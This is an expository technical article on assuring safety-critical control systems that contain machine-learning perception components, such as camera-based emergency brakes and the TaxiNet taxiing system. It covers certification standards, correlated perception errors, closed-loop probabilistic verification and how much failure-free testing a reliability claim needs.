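# Assessing the reliability of safety-critical control systems that contain machine-learning components

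## Learned perception in control systems and the limits of conventional assurance

A safety-critical control system uses sensors, computers and actuators to govern a physical process, and can injure people if it goes wrong. Examples include aircraft flight controls, train protection, reactor shutdown systems and the anti-lock brakes of a car. For decades engineers have built the software for such systems by writing down what it must do, programming it line by line, and checking the program against the written requirements. More recently, manufacturers have begun to add learned components, whose behaviour developers obtain by training on data instead of writing it out. Control systems usually use these components for perception, which means turning camera images, radar echoes or laser scans into a description of the surroundings.

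The reliability of a system is the probability that it meets its requirements over a stated time and under stated conditions. Engineers have well-tried methods for arguing that conventional software is reliable, but most of these methods rely on the assumption that a person wrote the software to a specification. Learned components do not fit this assumption, which is much of the reason they are difficult to assess.

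### A camera-based emergency brake

In a car that brakes automatically when a pedestrian steps into its path, a camera behind the windscreen delivers, say, thirty images a second. The perception component is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It turns each image into a list of objects, each with a label such as "pedestrian", a position, and a score for how strongly the image matches the label. Decision logic, which is ordinary program code, divides the distance to the object by the closing speed to get the time left before a collision. If that time falls below a set limit, the logic commands the brake actuator. The car slows, the scene in front of the camera changes, and the loop repeats with the next image.

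Of the four stages (sensor, perception, decision, actuator), only perception is learned, but the decision logic gets all its information about the street from the network's list. If the pedestrian is missing from the list, the logic will not brake for them.

Whether such an error becomes a hazard depends on how long it lasts, as an illustrative calculation shows. The car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to build pressure and then slow the car at 8 m/s², it stops in about 16 metres: 4 during the delay and 12 under braking (v²/2a). That leaves nearly 9 metres to spare, which the car covers in 0.63 seconds, or nineteen images. The car therefore still stops in time if the network misses the pedestrian in one image, or in ten. If the network misses the pedestrian for a full second, only 11 metres remain when the brake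 command goes out, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h.

False detections are also dangerous. If the network labels the shadow of a bridge as a pedestrian, the car brakes hard on an open motorway, and the lorry behind may run into it. Designers can suppress many brief false detections by making the decision logic wait a sixth of a second for confirmation, but the wait uses up 2.3 of the 9 spare metres when the pedestrian is real.

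In both cases, the camera works, the processor executes every instruction correctly, and the decision logic follows its rules, so an engineer looking for a faulty part would not find one.

### Reliability, safety, assurance and certification

Safety here means freedom from physical harm caused by the controlled system. No system is perfectly safe, so engineers work with risk, which combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. They consider a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses the term in the same way.

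A reliable system can be unsafe, because reliability is relative to the requirements, and the requirements may omit a hazard. If an emergency brake is specified only for pedestrians in daylight and stops for every one of them, it is perfectly reliable, but the vehicle may still hit a cyclist at night. Something similar happened at Warsaw in 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 touched down on one main landing gear on a wet runway. The aircraft's logic blocked the spoilers and reverse thrust until the other gear was down too, about nine seconds later. The logic worked as its designers had specified, but the aircraft overran the runway and two people died.

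An unreliable system can fail safely. If an automatic brake detects dirt on its lens twice a month, switches itself off and lights a warning lamp, its reliability is poor, but the driver can still brake, though perhaps less promptly if they have come to rely on the system. Railway engineers likewise design signals to turn red when a circuit fails. This approach requires a safe state to fall back on, such as stopping the train. An aircraft at cruising height cannot switch off its flight controls and wait, so for those controls safety and reliability are nearly the same thing.

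Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system meets its safety requirements. A network might be safe enough and still lack assurance because no one can show that it is safe. Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or an accredited body, that a product meets stated requirements. That decision can be no more reliable than the assurance behind it, and it does not cover hazards that the requirements omit.

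### How conventional assurance works

The conventional procedure starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the system could hurt someone. For the brake, these include failing to brake for a person and braking without cause. In risk assessment, the engineers estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is. They then choose safeguards and write safety requirements, each with a way to test it. The National Academies describe much the same sequence and continue it through design, testing and certification to maintenance in service.

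Engineers commonly draw the development process as a V. They work down the left arm by dividing the system's requirements into requirements for subsystems and then for single components, until a programmer can turn each one into code. They work up the right arm by testing units of code against the component requirements, assembled subsystems against the subsystem requirements, and finally the whole car against the system requirements. Verification checks that each part meets its written specification, while validation checks that the specification itself was right, so that a car that satisfies every requirement will actually stop for people.

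Tracing connects the two arms by requiring engineers to identify, for every requirement, the code that implements it and the test that exercises it. For example, if the brake must engage when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds, the decision logic contains a comparison between a variable and 1.2, and a tester can feed in 1.19 and 1.21 and see whether the command changes. Engineers also trace code back to requirements, because a line that no requirement explains may do something nobody intended. To find such lines, testers derive their tests from the requirements and record which parts of the code run, a measure known as structural coverage. Code that never runs indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or an unwanted function.

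The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also set numerical targets for large aeroplanes, which depend on the effect of a failure condition. A catastrophic condition, which would typically kill most or all of the people on board, must have an average probability of the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" conditions, the next grade down, and 10⁻⁵ for "major" ones. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, whatever its probability.

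The 10⁻⁹ figure was derived from rough estimates. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these were caused by the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems combined. Regulators then assumed, quite arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them, giving 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

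IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, has four integrity levels, which set how strict the development and the evidence must be. Each level also has a range of failure figures. For a function that has to act at most once a year, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, the range is for the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when needed. For functions that act more often or continuously, the range is for dangerous failures per hour.

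| Integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A shutdown system with a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³, the border between levels 2 and 3, will fail about once in a thousand years if the plant needs it once a year. The emergency brake belongs in both columns. Failing to brake for a pedestrian is a failure on demand, and a driver may go years without such a demand, but the brake can wrongly respond to a shadow in any hour of driving.

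These figures apply primarily to hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. Software does not fail in these ways, because a programming error is present from the start and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. Neither IEC 61508 nor DO-178C, the software standard for aircraft, requires developers to measure their code's failure rate. DO-178C assigns software a level from A to E according to the harm a failure could cause, and the level determines how much checking developers must do. At level C, tests must execute every statement. At level A, testers must also show that each condition within each decision can change the outcome on its own.

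Nobody has shown by measurement that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. That rate is inferred from the careful process used to develop the software, and the main support for the inference is aviation's safety record. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies equate to taking one flight a day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. This record is decent evidence that the process as a whole works, but only for software that people wrote, traced and reviewed.

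### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Developers of a pedestrian detector begin with images in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. The network starts with arbitrary weights, so its first outputs are useless. A training program measures how far the network's boxes are from the human-drawn ones and expresses this as a single number, the loss. It computes which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all the changes at once, and moves on to the next batch of images. After many thousands of rounds, the network stops improving on images held back from training, and the developers freeze the weights.

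In a car's learned perception system, the requirement "detect a pedestrian" cannot be traced to any line of code or any single weight. The code multiplies and adds, and with different weights it would detect a different kind of object. Almost every weight contributes to the output for almost every image. A reviewer who read the whole program and found no mistake would learn almost nothing about whether the car stops for people.

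The requirement to detect pedestrians is also hard to specify, and *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) uses it as an example of this problem. A person in a wheelchair is presumably a pedestrian, as is a child in a costume or someone whose legs alone are visible below a parked van, but a life-sized figure on a poster is not. An engineer can keep adding cases, but each still relies on a person to recognise it, and none can be turned into a condition on pixel values. Learned components tend to have this difficulty, because engineers would have much less reason to train a network if they could write the condition down and program it directly.

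Training examples take the place of a written specification, but they specify the task incompletely. A one-megapixel colour image with 256 levels per channel has 256 to the power of three million possible values, a number with more than seven million digits. Almost all of these images are noise that no camera will record, but the realistic ones are still far too numerous to collect. Developers therefore have to assume that when an image lies between two training examples, the network's output for it will lie between its outputs for those two. The National Academies caution that some learning algorithms have trouble meeting this smoothness assumption.

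If the data set is the specification, there is no basis for saying that the data set is wrong. A network trained on images without wheelchair users would conform to its specification even if it overlooked wheelchair users. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping requirements for the car that do not depend on the data, such as "the car shall not strike a person in a wheelchair", and checking the data against them. In the V-model, hazard analysis, system requirements and validation of the finished vehicle still work much as before, but the steps between the component's requirement and its code no longer do.

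The contrast with conventional software is somewhat overstated, because programmers who wrote vision code by hand also tuned thresholds on sample images and had no complete definition of a pedestrian. But a hand-written detector has perhaps a few dozen such thresholds, and its programmer can explain what each is for, whereas nobody can explain the purpose of each of the ten million weights in a learned detector.

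In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, insist that a network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. A frozen network normally returns the same answer for the same image. They also say that it responds consistently to similar inputs, but this seems too generous, since researchers have repeatedly changed a network's answer by altering an image in ways a person would barely notice.

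### The SAE and EUROCAE statement of concerns

Aviation's standards bodies have assessed whether their existing standards can be applied to machine learning. SAE International, an engineering standards body based in the United States, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. By early 2021 it had more than 500 members from manufacturers, airlines, research and regulators. It published its first document on 30 April 2021 as both AIR6988 and ER-022. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews whether current software, hardware and system standards are compatible with typical machine-learning development, for equipment in the air and on the ground. The notice announcing EUROCAE's *ER-022* describes the same document more bluntly, as an analysis of "how and why existing standards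 cannot be reliably used". Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported the conclusion that existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means of showing compliance.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list five hurdles, which they credit to this statement and to an earlier report from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, an industry research group. Two of them already appeared in the emergency brake example. The intended behaviour comes from training instead of written requirements, and engineers cannot link individual weights to requirements.

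They also point out that structural coverage is not a meaningful measure for verifying a neural network. Every image exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test, such as one photograph of an empty road, can achieve 100 per cent coverage of the pedestrian detector. Full coverage of hand-written code takes much more work to reach and gives the tester useful information.

Another hurdle is handling inputs beyond the training data. Developers have to show that the network performs acceptably on such inputs (generalisation) and find unintended behaviour in rare conditions, and both are difficult when no requirement describes those conditions. The last hurdle is that the network may behave differently in the vehicle than in the laboratory. Developers train it on powerful computers with high numerical precision, but it then runs on a small embedded processor, often with lower precision.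 If the detection threshold is 0.50 and a pedestrian scores 0.51 in the laboratory but 0.49 in the car, the car misses a pedestrian that the network detected in the laboratory test.

Gabreau and colleagues, presenting the committee's work two months before publication, put more weight on data and explanation. Data have to be accurate, complete, traceable and representative of what the system will encounter, and the last of these is the hardest to achieve. A trained model relies on correlations, but a person who asks why the brake did not engage wants to know the cause. Pilots, accident investigators and software developers will also want different explanations of the same event.

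The existing standards may have a more serious problem than missing guidance. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) raises the concern that even where the standards can be applied to a learned component, following them may not serve the intent of certification. In the coverage example, a developer could run the one photograph, record 100 per cent and file the result as evidence. This would satisfy the letter of the objective, but the file would contain no information about pedestrians. Meeting an objective in this way is worse than plainly failing it, because a failure would be visible.

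The committee's solution keeps most of the existing structure and adds a new standard for learned components. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, places this standard between the system-level standards above and the software and hardware standards below. The chain of assurance for the emergency brake also fails at about the same level.

### What weight the documents carry

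Documents in this field differ greatly in authority, which is hard to judge from their titles. A research report is not binding, and its authority depends only on its evidence. It can also appear long after the work is finished. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) was published in June 2026, although the work ended in September 2024, and its abstract still reports uncertainty about how to certify learned components with confidence.

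Standards bodies also publish documents that provide information but set no requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls them technical reports, such as ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) on functional safety and AI, and SAE calls them information reports. The statement of concerns is an information report, so it contains no requirements for a manufacturer to comply with. Another, the *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), explicitly warns that its contents are recommendations, not regulatory requirements. A publicly available specification, such as ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) on AI in road vehicles, contains requirements, but it rests on a narrower consensus than a full standard, and ISO must convert or withdraw it within six years.

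A full standard represents agreement across an industry, and its use is voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires it. A draft does not yet have that agreement. The first SAE ballot on ARP6983/ED-324 drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August to mid-September 2025. At that time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. Figures and objectives in such a draft are likely to change.

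Regulators' documents also differ in how much force they carry. EASA's concept papers, which develop its idea of learning assurance, are guidance on what the agency expects of early applicants. They gain force one project at a time, when EASA attaches special conditions to a particular product. The FAA uses issue papers in a similar way, and an agreement reached in one settles the matter for that applicant's case. A regulation is binding, whereas a proposed rule is a draft that a regulator publishes for comment and may still change or abandon.

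A regulator can recognise a standard as an acceptable means of complying with a regulation, as EASA has done for DO-178C. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) summarises EASA's central provisions as requiring aircraft systems to perform their intended function safely under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. The paper forecasts no change to that text for components that stop learning before they enter service, but reports that the recognised standards gave too little guidance for a complete demonstration of compliance. In 2021, a manufacturer with a learned component therefore had the same obligation as any other manufacturer but no recognised way to show compliance.

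## What a failure rate means for a perception component and for the whole system

The National Academies, which advise the US government on scientific questions, published their report on machine learning in safety-critical systems in October 2025. It covers systems that act on the physical world, such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, but not purely digital ones such as chatbots. It uses evidence up to the end of 2024. Much of the report is a research agenda, based on the finding that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, which they will have to reconcile.

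According to the report's summary, the best computer-vision algorithm classifies 97.0 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, while a safety-critical system commonly needs an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to 99.9999999 per cent accuracy. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

These figures have different units. The 97.0 per cent is a score per photograph. The committee gives no unit for 10⁻⁹, but in aviation it is a probability per flight hour for one catastrophic failure condition. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, likewise sets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for accidents in which the automated car is to blame.

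Converting the first figure to an hourly rate makes the gap look much larger. If a camera takes thirty images a second, or 108,000 an hour, a network that gets 3 per cent of them wrong makes 3,240 errors an hour. If every error were a dangerous failure, the network would miss the target by a factor of about three trillion, rather than the thirty million implied by the committee's figures. But hardly any of these errors would hurt anyone, because most images of a road show nobody in the car's path, and the emergency brake described earlier could miss a pedestrian in ten images and still stop in time.

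ImageNet is also a poor test of how well a network will perform on the road. Mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier is an error on the benchmark, but a car should brake for either dog. Yet the benchmark does not test whether the network can judge how far away the dog is. The committee took the 97.0 per cent figure from a 2019 paper on a family of networks called EfficientNet. The figure is generous because an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. On first guesses alone, the same network scored 84.3 per cent.

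The comparison is therefore very little help in estimating the size of the gap. The committee's conclusion has better support elsewhere in the report. Training usually minimises the average error over a data set, so a learning algorithm can lower that average by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. A network with an average error of 3 per cent could fail every time in some situation that makes up 3 per cent of the data, and the average would not reveal this.

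The word "alone" in the conclusion also matters, because the committee wants engineers to build systems that reach the required rate from components that do not reach it by themselves, for instance by adding radar, fault detection or an estimate of the network's uncertainty. Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts, but to do so they need to know how the parts fail.

### Random hardware failures and systematic software faults

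ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, distinguishes two kinds of failure. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* quotes its definitions. Random hardware failures, such as a capacitor burning out, occur unpredictably during the life of a part and follow a probability distribution. Engineers can test thousands of capacitors to obtain a failure rate for the type, then use it to calculate the probability of combined failures. If two capacitors each have a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing in a year, and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same year is 10⁻⁸.

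A systematic failure has a definite cause, and removing it requires a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. For example, if a programmer types 0.12 instead of 1.2, every copy of the program has the same fault. ISO 26262 deals with both random and systematic failures in hardware, but only with systematic failures in software.

*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) justifies the lack of a number for software by arguing that measuring the probability of systematic failures is not feasible. This is too strong as a general claim, because a program that fails on one input in a hundred has a measurable failure rate, at least for a given mix of inputs. Relying on a strict process still makes sense, because developers must correct the faults they find, and they hope that the remaining faults cause failures too rarely to measure.

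A learned component's errors are systematic under the definition, since every car with the same weights will miss the same pedestrian in the same image. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) reads IEC 61508 this way and treats biased data sets as a counterpart of software bugs, but notes that the standard does not explicitly address machine learning. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that learned components do not fail in a new way, since most software failures are also wrong outputs for a given input.

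Developers usually fix a software fault by correcting the code, but a developer who finds that a perception network misses pedestrians with umbrellas has no faulty line to correct. They can add pictures of umbrellas and retrain the network, but retraining changes nearly all the weights and may cause misses elsewhere. They therefore release a network that they know to be wrong on, say, 3 per cent of images. A strict development process is not enough for a component with a known and substantial error rate, so the safety analysis also needs an estimate of how often it fails.

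*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) proposes treating a classifier's error probability much like that of hardware, whose failure rate also varies with conditions such as temperature. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues instead that hardware techniques do not apply to learned models, and that counting random failures does not help find the design problems that cause systematic ones.

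The second point is correct, but a rate can help predict harm even if it explains nothing. The temperature analogy is useful because it makes the failure rate depend on conditions. Its weakness is that engineers know in advance that temperature matters and can test a part at −40 °C and at 85 °C, while nobody may have considered the conditions that cause a network to fail. For example, the National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

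The randomness in a detector's failures comes mostly from the pedestrians, weather and light it encounters on the street. A failure rate therefore describes a network together with its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions it meets, so the same trained network will have different failure rates in Phoenix and Bergen.

### Five missed images in a row

Errors also have to occur close together in time to do harm, and calculating the risk as one would for hardware can give a badly wrong answer here. Suppose a driverless shuttle has to brake ten times an hour to avoid hitting a pedestrian. In each encounter, its camera takes five images early enough for the shuttle to stop. The detector misses the pedestrian in 3 per cent of images on average, and the shuttle hits the pedestrian only if the detector misses them in all five.

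If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.03⁵, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter.

Now suppose that in 1 per cent of encounters, low sun behind the pedestrian makes the detector miss 90 per cent of images. For the overall miss rate to stay at 3 per cent, the rate in the remaining encounters must be about 2.1 per cent (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.0212 = 0.03). The chance of five misses is then 0.01 × 0.90⁵ + 0.99 × 0.0212⁵, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³. The second term is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so practically every collision happens in low sun.

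| | Independent misses | Misses concentrated in low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate per image | 3% | 3% |
| Collisions per encounter | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.9 × 10⁻³ |
| Collisions per hour | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻² |
| Average time between collisions | 470 years of driving | 17 hours |

A test on randomly chosen images would give both detectors the same score. The first detector would fall within the range for integrity level 2 in IEC 61508, while the second would be far outside the range for any level.

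The usual improvements also reduce the risk much less in the low-sun case than when misses are independent. If the designers fit a faster camera, so that a collision requires ten misses in a row, the risk falls by a factor of forty million with independent misses, but only from 5.9 × 10⁻³ to 3.5 × 10⁻³ in the low-sun case. If they train the network until it is perfect in ordinary light, the overall miss rate in the low-sun case drops from 3 per cent to 0.9 per cent, but the shuttle hits almost exactly as many people as before.

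Some published calculations assume independence. *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions* (Si, Krini and colleagues, 2022) considers a pedestrian detector with a score of 90.2 per cent and takes a majority vote over three images. If the images are independent, the score rises to 97.3 per cent. But the detector can process up to 65.8 images a second. At that speed, three successive images span 30 milliseconds, in which a person walking at normal pace moves about four centimetres, so a detector that misses the person in the first image will very probably miss them in the third.

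*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) shows what a designer can claim without assuming that misses are independent. In its example, a car with automatic braking approaches a stationary obstacle. The car hits the obstacle only if the detector misses it in every image, so the chance of a collision cannot exceed the lowest miss rate for any single image. For the shuttle, that limit is 3 per cent per encounter, however the misses are related.

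They regard independence as the most optimistic case one can reasonably hope for, because an error in one image tends to make an error in the next more likely. The same 3 per cent miss rate could then mean a collision risk anywhere from 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻² per encounter, a range of more than a million to one.

The method relies only on the pessimistic limit. If a road has fewer than one obstacle per 100 kilometres, and the detector misses fewer than one obstacle in a thousand in a single image, the car will have fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. This argument is sound but demanding, since it ignores the detector's chances of spotting the obstacle in other images. To claim a risk of 10⁻⁸ per encounter, the designers would have to show a miss rate of 10⁻⁸ in a single image.

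A less pessimistic claim needs evidence about how long the misses last. In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another vehicle avoided more collisions as it detected that vehicle more often, but only up to a detection frequency of about 75 per cent. Even with a low detection probability, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough.

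*The missing link* (2021) builds this step into a safety argument for automated driving. The perception component works on single images, but a hazard arises from a pattern of errors across several. For example, if the component repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car, the vehicle may misjudge that car's speed and turn left in front of it. Engineers using this method must write an expression linking the probability of the pattern to the probabilities of errors in single images, and the expression may differ between sets of conditions.

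The National Academies recommend dividing the conditions of use into scenarios and verifying the error rate in each. For the shuttle, a separate test in low sun would expose the problem. But someone has to think of testing in low sun first, and the committee acknowledges that developers cannot check before deployment whether their data cover all the important kinds of variation.

### Carrying perception errors through the control loop

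The shuttle example treats each encounter as a separate event with a fixed number of images. In a system that steers, an error also changes the next images the camera takes. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated this effect for an experimental Boeing system that guides an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway.

A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and a 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller steers to correct the error, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line or point more than 35 degrees away from it.

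Modelling every photograph the camera might take is out of the question, so the researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and its heading into left, straight and right. This gives fifteen possible states. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it reported each band. It was right about the position in 62 per cent of images and about the heading in 70 per cent, but its accuracy depended heavily on where the aircraft was pointing:

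| True heading | Images | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The controller and the aircraft's motion follow simple rules. These rules and the error probabilities together form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. PRISM, a program for analysing such models, computes the probability that the aircraft breaks one of the two limits within a given number of steps.

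In a two-step example, the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight. TaxiNet often misreads the heading as left, and the published probabilities imply a 27 per cent chance that the controller steers right. In the model, this moves the aircraft one band to the right and leaves it pointing right. The network is much worse at recognising this heading, and there is a 3.7 per cent chance that a second misreading makes the controller steer right again, which takes the aircraft past 35 degrees. The risk from this sequence alone is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 per cent. An average accuracy of 70 per cent does not show that the first error leads the aircraft into a state where a second is more dangerous.

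A one per cent risk in two steps would be far too high for a real aircraft, but the model is very coarse, since a single steering command shifts the aircraft by a whole band.

The researchers also modelled a check that inspects values inside the network and rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. It accepted 82.1 per cent of the images. On these, heading accuracy rose to 76 per cent, and the computed risk to the aircraft fell. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The model treats each picture as independent, with a 17.9 per cent chance of rejection, so ten in a row have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. On a foggy taxiway, however, successive pictures will look much alike, so ten rejections in a row are more likely than the model assumes.

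Păsăreanu and colleagues state their main assumptions. The mix of images must stay the same over time, and the test images must be independent samples from that mix. To keep the model simple, they also treat errors in position and heading as unrelated. Their use of a Markov chain again requires the images to be independent, in the sense that once the aircraft's true state is known, a misreading in one image does not make a misreading in the next more likely.

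Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, examined what analysts miss by making this assumption. They divided Boeing's images by lighting and found that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25 per cent on bright images and 53.87 per cent on dark ones. They computed the worst-case probability that the aircraft would break a limit within forty steps, assuming at least a 90 per cent chance that it started on the line and pointing straight. The probability was 3.0 per cent if the light stayed bright and 55.1 per cent if it stayed dark. It was 30.7 per cent when the model redrew the lighting at every step from the pooled images.

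Light does not change at random from one picture to the next while an aircraft taxis, so the pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright run and little more than half the correct figure for a dark one. It is fairly close to the average for equal numbers of bright and dark runs, which is 29 per cent. Pooling does less damage here than in the shuttle example because the aircraft's safety depends less on long sequences of errors being rare. But an airport deciding whether to allow the system at night needs the separate figures. Watson and colleagues warn against taking any of the absolute probabilities too seriously, because the model is so abstract.

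Sampling error also makes the results less certain. Only 398 of the 11,108 images showed the aircraft in the leftmost band, so the error probabilities there are rough estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to compute confidence intervals for their results, but the software could not analyze more than four steps within two hours.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models predict collisions in a driving simulator. They used an emergency brake with the YOLO11 object detector and a stationary red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. In 500 approaches at constant speed, they recorded how often the detector recognised the Prius at each distance, which gave 181,000 data points. They then ran 500 trials with the brake active, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The approaching car crashed in 330 of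 these trials.

The researchers grouped the detection data by distance and built several models to predict the probability of avoiding a crash. One model treated the measured detection frequencies as exact, and its predicted range never contained the true probability, however finely the researchers divided the distances. Their own model gave each distance group a confidence interval, then widened it to allow for changes in detection within the group. Its predicted range always contained the true probability, although it became very wide when the groups were large. In a safety argument, it is more useful for a range to contain the true value than to be narrow, but this test used only one obstacle in one simulator.

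*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method based on how large perception errors can be rather than how often they occur. The method uses sample data to find limits that the errors will stay within with high confidence, with different limits for different states of the vehicle. It then computes all the positions the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within those limits. If none of them is dangerous, the vehicle is safe with the stated confidence, provided that the conditions in use resemble those in the sample.

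A failure rate for the whole system must also include errors outside perception. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) combines perception failures with failures of the driving policy, the part of an automated car that decides how to respond. The model's accident risk depended mainly on how often the policy mishandled hazards that the car had perceived correctly and in time. This result follows largely from the assumption that perception failures are rare. Suppose a car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, mishandles one in 1,000 of those it sees, and crashes in every such case. A perfect detector would then prevent only about one crash in eleven. If the car overlooked one hazard in 100, the same detector would prevent about ten in eleven.

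## How much testing a reliability claim requires

Testing exposes bad systems quickly. The shuttle whose detector fails in low sun, for example, hits a pedestrian in about one encounter in 170, so it has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 510 encounters without a collision. At ten encounters an hour, 51 hours of driving would very probably reveal the problem, provided that the sun is low as often during the test as in service. Showing that a system is good takes far longer, because a somewhat worse system would probably also have completed the same test without a failure.

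### The bound for failure-free testing

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and one failure does not make another more or less likely. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). If testers run it for T hours and see no failure, they can reject any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies

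e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05)/T, or about 3/T.

After 1,000 hours of testing without failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours. For a system that acts on demand, claiming a failure probability below p with the same confidence requires about 3/p demands without failure.

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
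|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

The figures in years are for a single unit running day and night. Testing can support the modest claims, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

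The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the test would produce no failures at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability requires stating what was believed about the rate before the test.

A system also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3 billion hours without failure. If the rate is a tenth of that, the chance is 74 per cent. A single failure raises the required test time to 4.7 billion hours.

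The calculation relies on several assumptions, and a learned component can violate any of them. If the failure rate changes with the seasons or as a lens ages, the formula limits only the average rate during the test. The test has to represent real operation. If all the failures happen in low sun, and the test route has a tenth as much low sun as the streets where the shuttle will run, the real failure rate could be ten times the limit. All the hours have to come from the same system, with the same weights, camera and decision logic. Observers have to notice every failure. If they overlook half of them, the limit doubles to 6/T. A detector that misses a pedestrian on the pavement causes no accident, so nobody will notice unless someone checks the recording.

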